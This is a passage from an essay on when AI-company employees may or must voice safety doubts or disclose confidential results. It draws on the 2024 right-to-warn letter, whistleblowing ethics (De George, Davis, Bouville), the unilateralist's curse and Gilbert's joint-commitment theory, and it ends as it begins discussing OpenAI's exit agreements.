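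Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check that nobody can trace a report to them. This principle mostly concerns confidential facts, and it would turn some disclosures into authorised reports. The researcher, for example, could send her test results to a regulator through a channel that her company had approved. Anonymity would be hard to keep on a team of five, though, because if the regulator then asked the company about an experiment that only the team had seen, managers could narrow the source to its five members.

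The third principle is that companies should support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise risk-related concerns about their technologies with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation. It mainly protects dissent, and it would protect the researcher's job, since a company that dismissed her for her remark could hardly claim to have allowed it. The signatories accepted that staff must appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Her opinion contains no trade secret, but her results might, because a rival could learn from them which methods to avoid. The letter doesn't specify who decides what protection is appropriate, so a company could treat every unflattering test result as intellectual property and tell the public almost nothing while keeping to the wording of the principle.

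The fourth principle is the only one that clearly protects an employee who gives confidential facts to the public. The company would promise not to retaliate against staff who share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before going public. Until then, employees would remain free to go to the public directly, which gives a company a good reason to create the process.

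It is unclear when a process has failed, but a reasonable reading is that it has failed if nobody with the knowledge and power to deal with the danger has given the employee a serious answer while there is still time to act. If every rejected complaint counted as a failure, any employee who lost an argument could publish her evidence. But a company could satisfy the principle by sending polite refusals if the process failed only when nobody read the complaint.

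### How far the companies went

OpenAI had responded to some of these complaints before the letter came out. It had said it would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, which met at least part of the first principle. A week before the letter, it had also announced a Safety and Security Committee that, according to VentureBeat, included many of its board members. The committee didn't satisfy the second principle, because the signatories wanted staff to be able to reach people outside the company and had written that they didn't trust corporate governance to do this work.

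By September 2026, practice at OpenAI and Anthropic had moved closer to the third principle, as staff at both companies voiced alarm in public while still employed there. Anthropic's agreement to let METR staff work inside the company gives its employees an independent organisation to talk to, in line with the second principle, but an employee who talks to a METR researcher in person isn't anonymous. At OpenAI, more than two years after the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni were still asking for written rules on what staff may tell outside safety organisations.

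The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because it would have to tolerate the release of its own secrets by someone whose judgement it may think poor. A company could reasonably want to know in advance what such a person would have to show, a question philosophers had tried to answer long before AI companies existed.

### De George's conditions

Richard De George, a philosopher of business ethics, proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it in full. Employees may go public with information about the safety of a product if they meet three conditions, and they have a moral obligation to do so if they also meet two more. The researcher does badly on them:

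| Condition | Needed for | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm | Permission | Arguably |
| She has told her superiors about her concerns | Permission | No; she nodded in January |
| If they did not satisfy her, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board | Permission | No |
| She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong | Obligation | No |
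| She has strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm | Obligation | No |

She has no product to complain about, since the next model doesn't exist yet. But TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* states the harm condition more broadly, to cover harm an organisation does through its "product or policy". An assumption that guides which models the company releases could count as part of a policy.

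De George also writes of harm that the product *will* do, but the researcher can only estimate the chance of harm. She gives the methods an 80% chance of failing. Suppose she also thinks that a failure would have a 5% chance of killing many people. She then puts the chance of this disaster at 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, so she believes that the model probably won't do serious harm. But nobody would call an airliner safe if it had a 4% chance of crashing on its first flight, so the condition makes more sense if it covers serious risks too.

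She could meet the two conditions about internal channels by speaking up at the next team meeting, then writing to her managers, then to the board, but this might take months. De George's rule works well for a car with a dangerous fuel tank, because the company will still be selling the car next year. It works less well if an AI company plans to release its model on Friday, because the board might not answer her until after the release.

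She would find it much harder to get documented evidence that the company is wrong. Her credence of 20% is a judgement, and an impartial observer could ask why he should trust it over the 80% of a colleague who has seen the same results. With today's knowledge, perhaps nobody could prove that an alignment method will fail on a model that no one has built. A rule that requires such proof will seldom oblige anyone to warn of a new kind of danger before it has caused damage.

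She could more easily document a more modest complaint, that the company has overstated its confidence. If the company tells the public that the methods will work, but the five people who know most about them put the chance anywhere between 20 and 80%, an observer might recognize the overstatement without knowing whether the methods will work. But to prove that her colleagues' estimates vary this much, she would have to reveal what they think.

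One quotation in a newspaper seldom prevents the harm, because it seldom stops a company from releasing a model. Coxon's thread reached a very large audience, but even Coxon had no strong evidence beforehand that it would slow anyone down.

Under De George's rule, the researcher has no duty to release the test results and, for now, isn't permitted to. But the rule has little bearing on whether she may state her opinion. De George was writing about employees who make information about a product public, and he had good reasons to set strict conditions for them. Such information can badly damage a company and the people who work there, and an employee who has misread it can't take it back. If the researcher says only that she personally doubts the methods, she reveals no confidential fact and doesn't claim to prove anything.

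She still has some reason to object inside the company first. Her manager might persuade her that she has misread the results, and her colleagues would rather hear about her doubts from her than from a newspaper. But it would be odd to require her to go before the board first when she will label her opinion as an opinion. She also does not need evidence that would convince an impartial observer. She should say how confident she really is and be honest about how much evidence she has.

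### Davis's duty to avoid complicity

Another philosopher, Michael Davis, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that theories like De George's conflict with what we know about whistleblowers. Many whistleblowers suffer heavily for speaking. They often reveal wrongs that threaten nobody with injury, and they often fail to prevent the harm they warn about.

Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly opposed the January 1986 launch, in which all seven astronauts died, and later testified before the presidential commission that investigated it. His testimony couldn't save the crew, but Davis thinks it mattered because Boisjoly would have helped to falsify the record by staying silent. A defender of De George could reply that an accurate record of one accident helps to prevent the next.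 That seems true, but this benefit is more distant than the one De George seems to have had in mind when he set his conditions.

Davis argues that the whistleblower's duty comes from her own part in the wrong. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes him as writing that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". According to CIO Wiki's summary of the rule he gave in 2003, an employee must blow the whistle when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work "will contribute … to the wrong if … she does not publicly reveal what she knows".

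Davis's rule doesn't require her to expect success, so it can oblige her to speak when De George's would not. The reverse can happen too. Suppose an accountant at the AI company comes across documents proving that a model is dangerous, and has strong evidence that publishing them would stop its release. If she has tried the internal channels, De George would say she must go public. Davis's rule gives her no such duty if her work contributes nothing to the release.

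The researcher contributes to the company's plan by designing experiments for it, but Davis's theory also requires a wrong, and her case lacks one. A company that bets on an assumption she thinks unlikely may be making a mistake, but people can disagree with her about the odds without doing anything wrong. If the company's managers shared her doubts and told the public that the methods will work, they would be deceiving people about a danger, and her experiments would make the deception more convincing. Her duty would therefore depend less on how likely she thinks the assumption is than on whether the managers believe what they say.

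Gambling with other people's lives without asking them could also be wrong, even if the company is honest about the odds. Coxon's complaint was close to this. If the researcher agrees with him, she might think she is complicit in a serious wrong. But Davis's duty is to reveal information, and she has little left to reveal if the company has already published the odds and the plan. A more natural response would be to stop taking part.

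Davis's theory covers only people who still work for the firm. Eight of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter had already left, and on his account they could no longer blow the whistle on their former employers, whatever other reasons they had to speak. The researcher could apparently escape the duty by resigning, since her future work would then contribute nothing. This is a weakness if the theory is meant to cover every case in which people should warn, because resigning would not reduce her knowledge of the danger or the public's need to hear about it.

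### Whether a duty can cost this much

In *Whistle-blowing and morality*, Bouville (2007) complains that De George draws the line between what is permitted and what is required without considering the employee. He cites Rothschild and Miethe, who interviewed whistleblowers and found that two thirds had lost their jobs or had to retire, and that 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. People whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem may be less likely to appear in such a study, so a typical warning may harm the employee less than these figures suggest, but it is still a lot to demand of someone.

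Bouville argues that people who call whistleblowing a duty are setting a rule for others that they don't follow themselves. Selling their houses and sending the money to starving people would save more lives than any whistleblower has, he says, yet nobody does it. He also argues that if whistleblowing is a duty, whistleblowers can't be heroes, because heroes do more than their duty.

Bouville's claim about heroes seems wrong. A firefighter who goes into a burning building may be doing her job, and people reasonably call her a hero because the job is so dangerous. The comparison with selling a house also ignores the researcher's part in building the system that worries her, which Davis thinks is crucial. Most people didn't cause the hunger they could relieve. But Bouville is right that the harm to the employee must count for something. A duty to warn may be reasonable if it leads to an awkward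 week at work, but too demanding if it ends her career.

If so, the letter's principles would affect what employees ought to do as well as what companies may do to them. The safer a company makes it to warn the public, the less its employees can justify silence by citing the personal risk. If her company honoured all four principles, the researcher would have a weaker excuse for staying silent than she has now.

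### Ten insiders and the unilateralist's curse

Even selfless employees may do harm if each of them feels free to disclose whatever she thinks the public should know. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. If they all act on their own judgement of the common good, the step will be taken too often, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value.

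Suppose ten insiders know how a new model hides its reasoning, and each is wondering whether to tell a journalist. Disclosure would do harm, perhaps because rivals would copy the design, but none of the ten knows this. Its true value is −1, on a scale where 0 means it makes no difference. Each insider's estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each insider discloses if her estimate is above 0.

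An insider will wrongly disclose if her error is greater than 1. The chance of that is about 0.16, so each insider has an 84% chance of getting it right. The secret stays safe only if all ten get it right, and the chance of that is 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.18. The chance that at least one of them discloses is therefore about 0.82, even though none of them is selfish or especially foolish.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a principle of conformity, under which each becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the bias. One way is to set a higher bar for one's own estimate. An insider should reason that if she is the one who discloses, she probably overestimated the value of disclosure more than the others did. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that the curse affects only people who fail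 to allow for it.

The table gives the chance that at least one of the ten discloses, depending on how high an estimate each of them demands, for a harmful disclosure with a true value of −1 and for a useful one with a true value of +1:

| Each discloses if her estimate is above | Harmful disclosure (−1) | Useful disclosure (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 21% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 82% |
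| 3 | 0.03% | 21% |

Raising the bar from 0 to 1 prevents most harmful leaks and almost none of the useful ones. When ten people can act, at least one will nearly always clear a moderate bar if the disclosure is really worth making. A much higher bar starts to suppress disclosures the public needs.

Another way to follow the principle is to act as the group decides but keep one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The insiders could hold a vote, or each could imagine how a vote would go. If the ten vote on the harmful disclosure and each has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that six or more favour it is about 0.2%. The researcher can consult her four teammates in this way without disclosing anything, because they have already seen the results. This gives her a reason to talk to them first, besides whatever she owes them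 as parties to a joint commitment.

The leak about Astra's design may have been a case of the curse. Whoever told The Information about it might have thought the public should know, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the article had damaged their work on the same problem. If they are right, one person's decision undid part of what a larger group was trying to do for the same cause. But nobody has publicly identified the source, who may have had different motives.

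A vote among insiders can also protect a secret that outsiders ought to know. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that revealed how badly it was going. Bostrom and colleagues concede that most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. They suggest that the imagined voters could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to see the papers. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also worried that conformity would help groups that are already powerful. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could break up by withdrawing. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate.

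This matters for AI companies because the people who could disclose a danger usually hold stock in the company and work with the people who created the danger. If the researcher imagines a vote on her test results, the voters should include some of the people a bad model could hurt. She can't know how they would vote on results they haven't seen, but she can ask whether they would want to see them.

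### Why nobody may speak

The model of the curse assumes that the speaker loses nothing by speaking. In practice she can lose her job, so each insider may hope that someone else will speak instead. People who see an accident on a busy street sometimes fail to call an ambulance for a similar reason. This bystander problem leads to too little disclosure, the opposite of the curse's effect.

Each insider may prefer that someone else give the warning, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In a simple model of it, adding people who know of the danger makes it less likely that the public will hear of it. Suppose all the insiders agree that a disclosure would be good. Each gains 2 if anyone makes it, and whoever makes it loses 1. An insider who speaks therefore gets 1 for certain, while one who stays silent gets 2 unless all the others are silent too, in which case she gets nothing.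 If everyone behaves alike, they settle where speaking and silence are equally attractive, which means that the chance of all the others staying silent is one half. With two insiders, each then stays silent half the time, and nobody speaks in 25% of cases. With ten, each stays silent about 93% of the time, and nobody speaks in about 46% of cases.

Some evidence suggests that whistleblowers worry about the consequences of speaking out. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) lists possible deterrents in 30 cases of whistleblowing: retaliation in 13 cases, social consequences in 14, and doubt that anyone would act on the information in 12. Many of the remaining cases were unclear, so these counts are probably too low. All 30 people eventually spoke, so the sample leaves out everyone whom such fears kept quiet.

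The researcher may also find that nobody supports her once she has spoken. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of Britain's National Health Service in which a complaint needs support from colleagues who are themselves implicated in the problem. If those colleagues are sufficiently implicated, none of them supports the whistleblower and the complaint fails, unless the violation is so severe that outsiders can verify it themselves. Protecting the whistleblower's job does not change what the colleagues do. The model is not evidence about real hospitals, but the researcher could easily face the same problem, since all five members of her team adopted the assumption. The letter's fourth principle would protect her if she published the results, but it would give her colleagues little reason to confirm that she had understood them correctly.

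Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle of conformity could make things worse if a group's members are already biased against acting alone. In the table above, suppose that fear for their jobs already leads the ten insiders to disclose only when their estimate reaches 2. A useful disclosure then happens 82% of the time. If they also adopt the principle and raise their threshold to 3, it happens only 21% of the time, and they prevent hardly any additional harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, defends unilateral action in general. It cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. This argument is too hasty when applied to AI, where one leaked design could help every careless developer at once, but it is a good reason not to assume that insiders disclose too much.

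Whether fear or overconfidence is the bigger problem probably depends on the secret. An employee who reveals that her company ignored a failed safety test mainly endangers herself and the company. If she reveals how to build a more dangerous model, she may endanger everyone, so she should be much more reluctant to trust her own judgement.

The unilateralist's curse is a much weaker argument against dissent than against leaking a design. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can undo their actions. If the researcher tells the journalist that the methods have a one in five chance of working, and later results are better, she can call him back and raise her estimate to three in five. Some readers will remember only the first figure. But a leaker can't undo a leak this way, because a rival who has read the design can keep using it.

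Leaking a secret also differs from voicing an opinion because it lets one person decide for the whole group. If ten insiders know a fact, the most reckless of them can make it public alone. An opinion settles nothing by itself, because the other nine can answer it. If a researcher is unusually gloomy, a journalist can find that out by calling her colleagues, provided that they are free to talk to him.

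## Whether employees are parties to the company's position

Gilbert's theory limits what the researcher's colleagues may tell a journalist only if they are parties to a joint commitment. The members of her team are, because all five let the assumption stand as the team's view at a meeting in January. Most people at an AI company have never attended a meeting like that. For example, an engineer who keeps the same company's computing clusters running joined in March. In April he read on the company's blog, "We believe our current alignment methods will work on the next generation of models." He thinks this is false. Nobody has asked him whether he would let the claim stand as the company's view, so it is unclear why he should owe anyone silence about it.

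### What reading a blog post does

Gilbert thinks that large groups of strangers can be jointly committed, and writes in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility* (2011) that such a commitment can form slowly and without the parties ever meeting. David Lefkowitz, in his review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, lists her conditions for such cases. The members must share an idea of who belongs to the group, such as "people living on the island". Each must be ready to commit with all the others and must have expressed this readiness as a member of the group, and this must be common knowledge among them. Gilbert accepts that only the facts can show whether a particular population meets these conditions.

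The engineer and his colleagues share an idea of the group, since they all know what it is to work at the company. But reading the post doesn't meet the other conditions. He has learned what the company's leaders say, but he has expressed nothing himself, and employees who read the post alone at their desks don't know who else has read it. An example from CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, shows why that knowledge could matter. A soap opera broadcast to villagers seemed to influence them only when they heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings, where each listener knew that others were hearing it too.

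Common knowledge can't require everyone to have read the post. In a company of 300 people, if each has a 99% chance of having read it, the chance that all of them have is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Gilbert presumably needs something looser, for instance that staff know in general terms that people at the company have shown they are ready. But those people must still have shown it somehow.

Lefkowitz explains that people can do this through their conduct, sometimes over a long period, if the background makes clear what that conduct means. The engineer has come to work every day since he read the post. But he is paid to come to work, so his colleagues can conclude only that he is willing to do his job.

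*Joint Commitment, Coercion and Freedom in Science* (Bouvier, 2009) gives a clearer example of commitment through conduct. In 1903, the French sociologists Émile Durkheim and Marcel Mauss published a paper that set out a research programme. Their younger colleagues hadn't written or signed it, but they regularly wrote for and edited the group's journal. Members of the group said "we" when presenting the programme's ideas, even in their own papers. Bouvier thinks the younger colleagues had joined the commitment almost explicitly.

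By this standard, an employee becomes a party mainly by speaking for the position. If the engineer gives a recruiting talk and says, "We think our methods will work," his colleagues can reasonably assume he has joined the commitment. On Gilbert's account, people can join an existing commitment as long as its parties are ready to have them. A safety lead who regularly presents the company's views is therefore much more likely to be a party than someone who maintains its computers.

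### Silence taken as assent

The engineer might also be bound because he didn't object. According to Bouvier, Gilbert thinks a self-appointed spokesman can commit a group's members if none of them openly disagrees when he speaks.

Bouvier's example is a lecture the physicist Niels Bohr gave in Como, Italy, in September 1927. According to the historian Mara Beller, Bohr meant to present both his own ideas and those of the physicists around his institute in Copenhagen. They hadn't asked him to or discussed the text together. Their letters show that some of them, especially Werner Heisenberg, rejected the lecture's central principle. But neither Heisenberg nor Wolfgang Pauli said so publicly, and other physicists took the principle to be the Copenhagen view. A month later, in Brussels, Heisenberg and Max Born announced that "we" regarded quantum mechanics as a complete theory. Bohr didn't object,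 and people again assumed the whole group agreed.

Bouvier argues that Gilbert has to treat these physicists as no less committed than Durkheim's circle. He finds this ethically troubling, because the spokesmen had more or less forced the commitment on the others. It is also doubtful that the physicists had a joint commitment at all. The audience's impression isn't enough to create one, since the members' readiness to commit has to be common knowledge among themselves. If they knew of one another's objections, they had some reason to think the matter was still open.

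Silence amounts to agreement in some settings. If someone at lunch says, "Pizza again, unless anybody objects," and nobody does, the group has settled on pizza. Everyone heard the proposal, could object without risk, and knew how the others would understand their silence. Company announcements seldom meet these conditions. Suppose 40 of the 100 people at a meeting are unwilling to let a claim stand as the group's view, but only four dare to say so. Then 36 of the 96 who stay silent, more than a third, are unwilling, and nobody in the room can tell which ones.

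Gilbert could reply that agreements bind even when people make them under pressure. That would apply to an employee who says yes because she is afraid of her manager, but it doesn't follow that an employee who is too afraid to speak has agreed.

Lefkowitz doubts that agreeing under threat gives a person a reason to act. He discusses Gilbert's example of Jack, who surprises Carol while she is robbing his house. She makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert thinks Carol is in a position to rebuke Jack if he calls them, though she wouldn't be morally justified in doing so. Lefkowitz agrees that Carol's rebuke would make a kind of sense, whereas it would be bizarre from another burglar, to whom Jack had promised nothing. But he denies that the promise gives Jack any reason not to call. If he is right, an employee whose manager bullied her into agreeing could understand the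 manager's complaint and still have no reason to comply.

If silence counted as assent, a dissenter would have to object as soon as she heard the position. Someone who disagreed with five blog posts would have to send five objections. That rule would give every doubter a reason to speak up immediately, so companies that dislike dissent should hope that silence doesn't bind anyone.

### Letting the leaders decide

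Gilbert's non-basic cases, in which a group has committed itself to whatever its leader decides, better explain how leaders could bind people they never consulted. In one, Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go," and he says, "Okay!" On Gilbert's account, Tom can now commit them both by choosing a place. All the employees of a company could similarly be jointly committed to letting the chief executive set its position. They could commit to a particular person or to whoever holds the office. A company would need them to commit to the office, because otherwise they would have to make a new commitment whenever a chief executive left.

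The engineer could then be a party to a position he had never heard of. Gilbert imagines a group jointly committed to letting one man, Rex, set its goals and choose members to carry them out. Rex can lead the group to do something horrible even though some members don't know he has set the goal and others voted against him. On her account, these members can truthfully say "We did it" even though they may be personally blameless.

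It would also explain why companies can change their positions without a vote. If every employee had become a party the way the researcher did, the company would need every employee's agreement to drop the position, which nobody expects. When OpenAI stopped expecting AGI to arrive in a single jump, an employee who still expected it could say that the company was making a mistake, but she could hardly say that it had needed her permission. So either most employees aren't parties to such positions, or they have left it to the leaders to adopt and abandon them.

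But when Tom chooses a restaurant, he commits Jane to going there with him, not to the view that the food is good. An employee who takes a job lets managers decide what he will work on, and probably who will speak for the company. Letting them decide what the staff will believe as a body about alignment is a further step. Suppose the engineer ignores a decision about how to build a cluster. A colleague could sensibly complain, "But we decided to do it the other way." If the engineer says over lunch that he doubts the alignment methods and the colleague replies, "But we decided that they'll work," the engineer will probably be baffled.

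Having similar employment contracts doesn't obviously commit employees to one another either, because each employee signs only with the company. Gilbert could answer that employees know their colleagues have signed similar contracts and expect them to follow the same leaders. That seems plausible for decisions about work but less so for opinions, especially at a company that publicly invites disagreement, as OpenAI does.

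If the engineer has given the leaders this authority, he must state their position when he speaks for the company, and he can't withdraw alone. He can still say that he personally disagrees, and he may even be able to protest in public. Gilbert notes that members who protest against their group's actions may not be violating the commitment on which the group rests, and that even if they are, they don't necessarily cease to be members.

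### Operative members and everyone else

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela's account fits companies more naturally. He distinguished a group's operative members, whose position makes it their job to decide its view, from its non-operative members, who tacitly accept that view or at least ought to. A company's operative members might be its board, or its chief executive and the few people who draft a policy. Only the operative members have to agree with one another in the way that Gilbert requires of every party. David Robinson led the writing of safety reports at OpenAI and was probably an operative member for them, but the engineer isn't one for anything the company publishes about safety.

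This account matches how companies produce their positions, but it doesn't explain why the other members ought to go along with them. If the engineer refuses to accept the position even tacitly, the company still has it, and we still need to explain what he has done wrong. One answer is that his job requires him to accept it, but then his duty is just an employee's duty to his employer. Another is that he agreed to let the operative members decide, but that again raises the question of which decisions he agreed to leave to them.

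Tuomela's distinction may also require little of a dissenter, since the engineer can accept the position at work without believing it. Suppose the company plans its chip purchases on the assumption that it won't need new alignment methods. He can install the chips on schedule and still tell a friend or a journalist that he thinks the assumption is wrong.

### What scientific communities suggest about companies

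Philosophers have asked similar questions about scientists, because Gilbert suggested that joint commitments can slow scientific change. *Passive Consensus and Active Commitment in the Sciences* (2010) uses historical cases to argue that the condition of common knowledge is hard to meet, even in Gilbert's weak sense. It raises serious doubts about whether implicit joint commitments are possible.

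One of its cases is the Austrian school of economics, which Bouvier also discusses. For years, Ludwig von Mises rejected Fritz Machlup, one of his closest students, for publicly defending views about method that differed from Mises's. Judging by his memoirs, Machlup did not realise he was supposed to be committed to Mises's principles until Mises reproached him, which would mean the commitment was not common knowledge. Bouvier thinks it was probably one-sided, because Mises expected Machlup to be loyal to the principles without feeling that he owed Machlup the same.

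An employee can test a manager's claim that "we all agreed" on a position by considering whether he would accept a rebuke from her if he abandoned it. If he would find that absurd, he is probably just asking her to obey him. He may be entitled to some obedience as her manager, but not because of a joint commitment.

These historical cases are few and depend on guesses about what people felt long ago. But the evidence for Gilbert's view is thin too. Bouvier (2018), in *Joint Commitment Model of Collective Beliefs*, objects that Gilbert offers only imaginary examples.

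Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, accepts that small research teams can easily form joint commitments to believe something, but thinks whole scientific communities rarely do. A community's members would have to know about the commitment and have some reason to join it. By the time a claim matters to a whole field, the evidence has usually convinced most of its members, who gain little by also making a joint commitment to believe it.

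Andersen thinks some medical conferences are exceptions. In 1994, the US National Institutes of Health held one on treating ulcers. A panel of 14 people, chosen for their expertise and neutrality, heard 22 researchers with different points of view, took comments from the audience and then deliberated in private. Andersen finds it plausible that the wider research community tacitly let the panel's statement stand as the community's own view, partly because members of the community had had a chance to be heard.

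A company falls somewhere between a research team and a scientific community. It has a reason to present a single view to the public, as the ulcer panel did, and its employees depend on one another's work. Wray, who argued that a group's belief is a kind of acceptance, thinks a group can have a view of its own only if its members depend on one another in this way, and that scientific communities don't qualify. So a company's size alone doesn't show that its employees can't be parties to its position.

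But an AI company's leaders are rarely neutral about its strategy, and many employees don't see a position until it is finished. If the company wanted their silence to count as agreement, it could copy the conference by circulating a draft and hearing from people who doubt it. It could also date the final version. The 1994 panel called its statement a "snapshot in time" of what was known, and that description would suit a statement about alignment methods too.

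### Commitments of the company and commitments in it

A company's commitment to a position doesn't imply that everyone who works there is committed to it, as Heim (2015) explains in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*. If some friends order a pizza together, the group owes the restaurant the whole price, and each friend owes the others a fair share. If one of them pays too little, her friends may rebuke her, but the waiter has no standing to complain as long as someone makes up the difference. She also can't settle her part of the bill by handing the waiter five dollars, because she never had a separate debt to the restaurant.

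Suppose the engineer's company promises the public that it won't release a model that fails certain tests. The company owes this to the public. If it breaks the promise, people can't hold the engineer to it personally, though they might blame him if he helped to break it. He owes his part of the work to those inside the company. He doesn't interfere with the company's promise by telling a journalist that he doubts its alignment methods. He is more like a friend who tells the waiter that she didn't enjoy the pizza than the friend who tries to settle her part of the bill.

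Heim treats whistleblowers differently because he thinks that by passing information about wrongdoing to outsiders, they leave the group and act for those outsiders. If a whistleblower wants to remain a member, the others have some ground for rebuking her, even when she has done the right thing. This seems too simple if the company is breaking its own promise. Suppose managers skip the tests and an employee tells a regulator. She has gone against her managers, but she is trying to make the company keep its commitment, so it would be odd to conclude that she has left the group and they haven't.

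### The team, the all-hands meeting and the published framework

The company might state its position in three settings: the researcher's team meeting in January, an all-hands meeting at which the chief executive tells 3,000 employees, "We believe our current methods will work," and a published safety framework that assumes the same thing. Gilbert's conditions give different results for each:

| Condition | Team of five | All-hands meeting | Published framework |
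|---|---|---|---|
| Members share an idea of who the group is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each is ready to let the claim stand as the group's view | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Each has expressed this readiness | Yes, in words or with a nod | Only if silence counts | Not by reading it |
| The readiness is common knowledge | Yes | No; they know only that everyone heard the claim | No |

The five members of the team are bound to one another. If a sixth joins in June, hears that the team expects the methods to work and says, "Fine by me," she becomes a party too, as long as the others are ready to include her. From then on, they also need her agreement to drop the view. But Andersen and Hanne Andersen argue that small groups can dissolve their commitments rather easily, and that changed circumstances sometimes let a member break one without risking a rebuke. If the next tests go badly, the researcher's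 colleagues may no longer complain when she says that the methods will fail.

At the all-hands meeting, the chief executive and any senior managers who settled the claim with him beforehand are bound to one another, but most of the audience isn't. The employees have common knowledge that he made the claim, but not that they are all ready to hold it with him. Applause doesn't change much, since people clap for many reasons. It would be different if he asked for objections, gave people time to raise them and had a record of treating objectors well. If he announced a decision instead of a belief, for example that the company will spend the year on its current methods, the staff would be bound because they have let him direct their work. They could still carry out the decision without sharing his confidence.

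The framework binds the people who wrote and approved it to one another if they agreed to let its assumptions stand. It also binds the company to the outsiders it promises things to. The engineer owes the company the work the framework assigns him. If the company has him tick a box to confirm that he has read the framework, he confirms that he knows what it contains, but he doesn't express a willingness to hold its assumptions as his group's view.

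A company could give its staff a larger part in setting its position. Andersen describes the code of practice that the European Mathematical Society introduced in 2012. The society's ethics committee drafted the code, and a council of about 100 delegates, who represented national societies and individual members, approved it. The society apparently planned to consider revising it every three years in light of members' comments. Andersen thinks the code may be said to express the society's view. If an AI company put its framework to delegates chosen by the staff, it could say with more justification that the staff had agreed to it.

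### What an employee owes without being a party

Employees who aren't parties to the company's position still have ordinary duties to their employer. In general, an employee should do his work carefully, follow reasonable instructions, protect confidential information and not pretend to speak for the company. He owes these duties to the company because he took the job. A manager can therefore complain if he neglects them, but a colleague can't accuse him of breaking an agreement the two of them never made.

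These duties mostly concern what he does, but they sometimes limit how he may express an opinion. A press officer paid to present the company's position can't use a press conference to argue against it. An engineer who runs safety tests can call them useless, but he must still run them properly. An instruction to refer journalists to the press office establishes who speaks for the company, but it may not forbid him to tell a journalist, in his own time and name, that he doubts the methods. The company could try to forbid that in his contract, though the law might not allow it. Loyalty gives him a reason not to harm the company needlessly, but if he sincerely believes its safety methods may fail, warning people is hardly needless.

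So if the journalist calls, the engineer can say, "The methods will probably fail," without breaking a joint commitment. If the researcher says the same about her team's plan, she wrongs four colleagues unless she adds that this is only her own view. Under Gilbert's theory, she is therefore less free to speak than he is, although her opinion is more useful to the public because she works on the methods and has seen the results.

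## Agreements that forbid criticism, and whether bought silence binds

Even if the engineer never became a party to his company's position, the company can ask him to sign a promise not to criticise it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to make such a promise for life. Anthropic asked some of its departing employees for something similar. Gilbert's theory implies that these promises bind even people who signed only because they feared losing money.

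### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) revealed the terms on 17 May. The agreement barred a former employee from criticising OpenAI for the rest of her life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. If she refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, she could lose all her vested equity, the stake in the company she had already earned by working there. At a start-up like OpenAI, this stake can be worth far more than an employee's salary. Piper noted that non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but that threats to vested equity are not.

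Five days later, Vox, the news site that had run Piper's story, published some of the documents. In a termination letter, OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's exit paperwork added the ban on criticism. In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had only seven days to sign before the paperwork expired. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another employee asked for two more weeks, the company said that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

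Most departing employees gave in and signed. When one refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said instead that he would be unable to sell it. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff couldn't sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges from time to time. Anyone excluded from every tender offer might never be able to sell their shares. The incorporation documents for the company that holds OpenAI's equity gave that company absolute discretion over who could take part, and let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

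OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, but a threat can work even if nobody carries it out. Suppose the researcher resigns from a company with the same terms. Her vested shares are worth $1 million, and she would pay $50,000 to stay free to criticise the company. She does better to sign if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the company will take the shares if she refuses. A good lawyer might tell her that the chance is 1%, so refusing would be the better choice, but she has only a week to find one.

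### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

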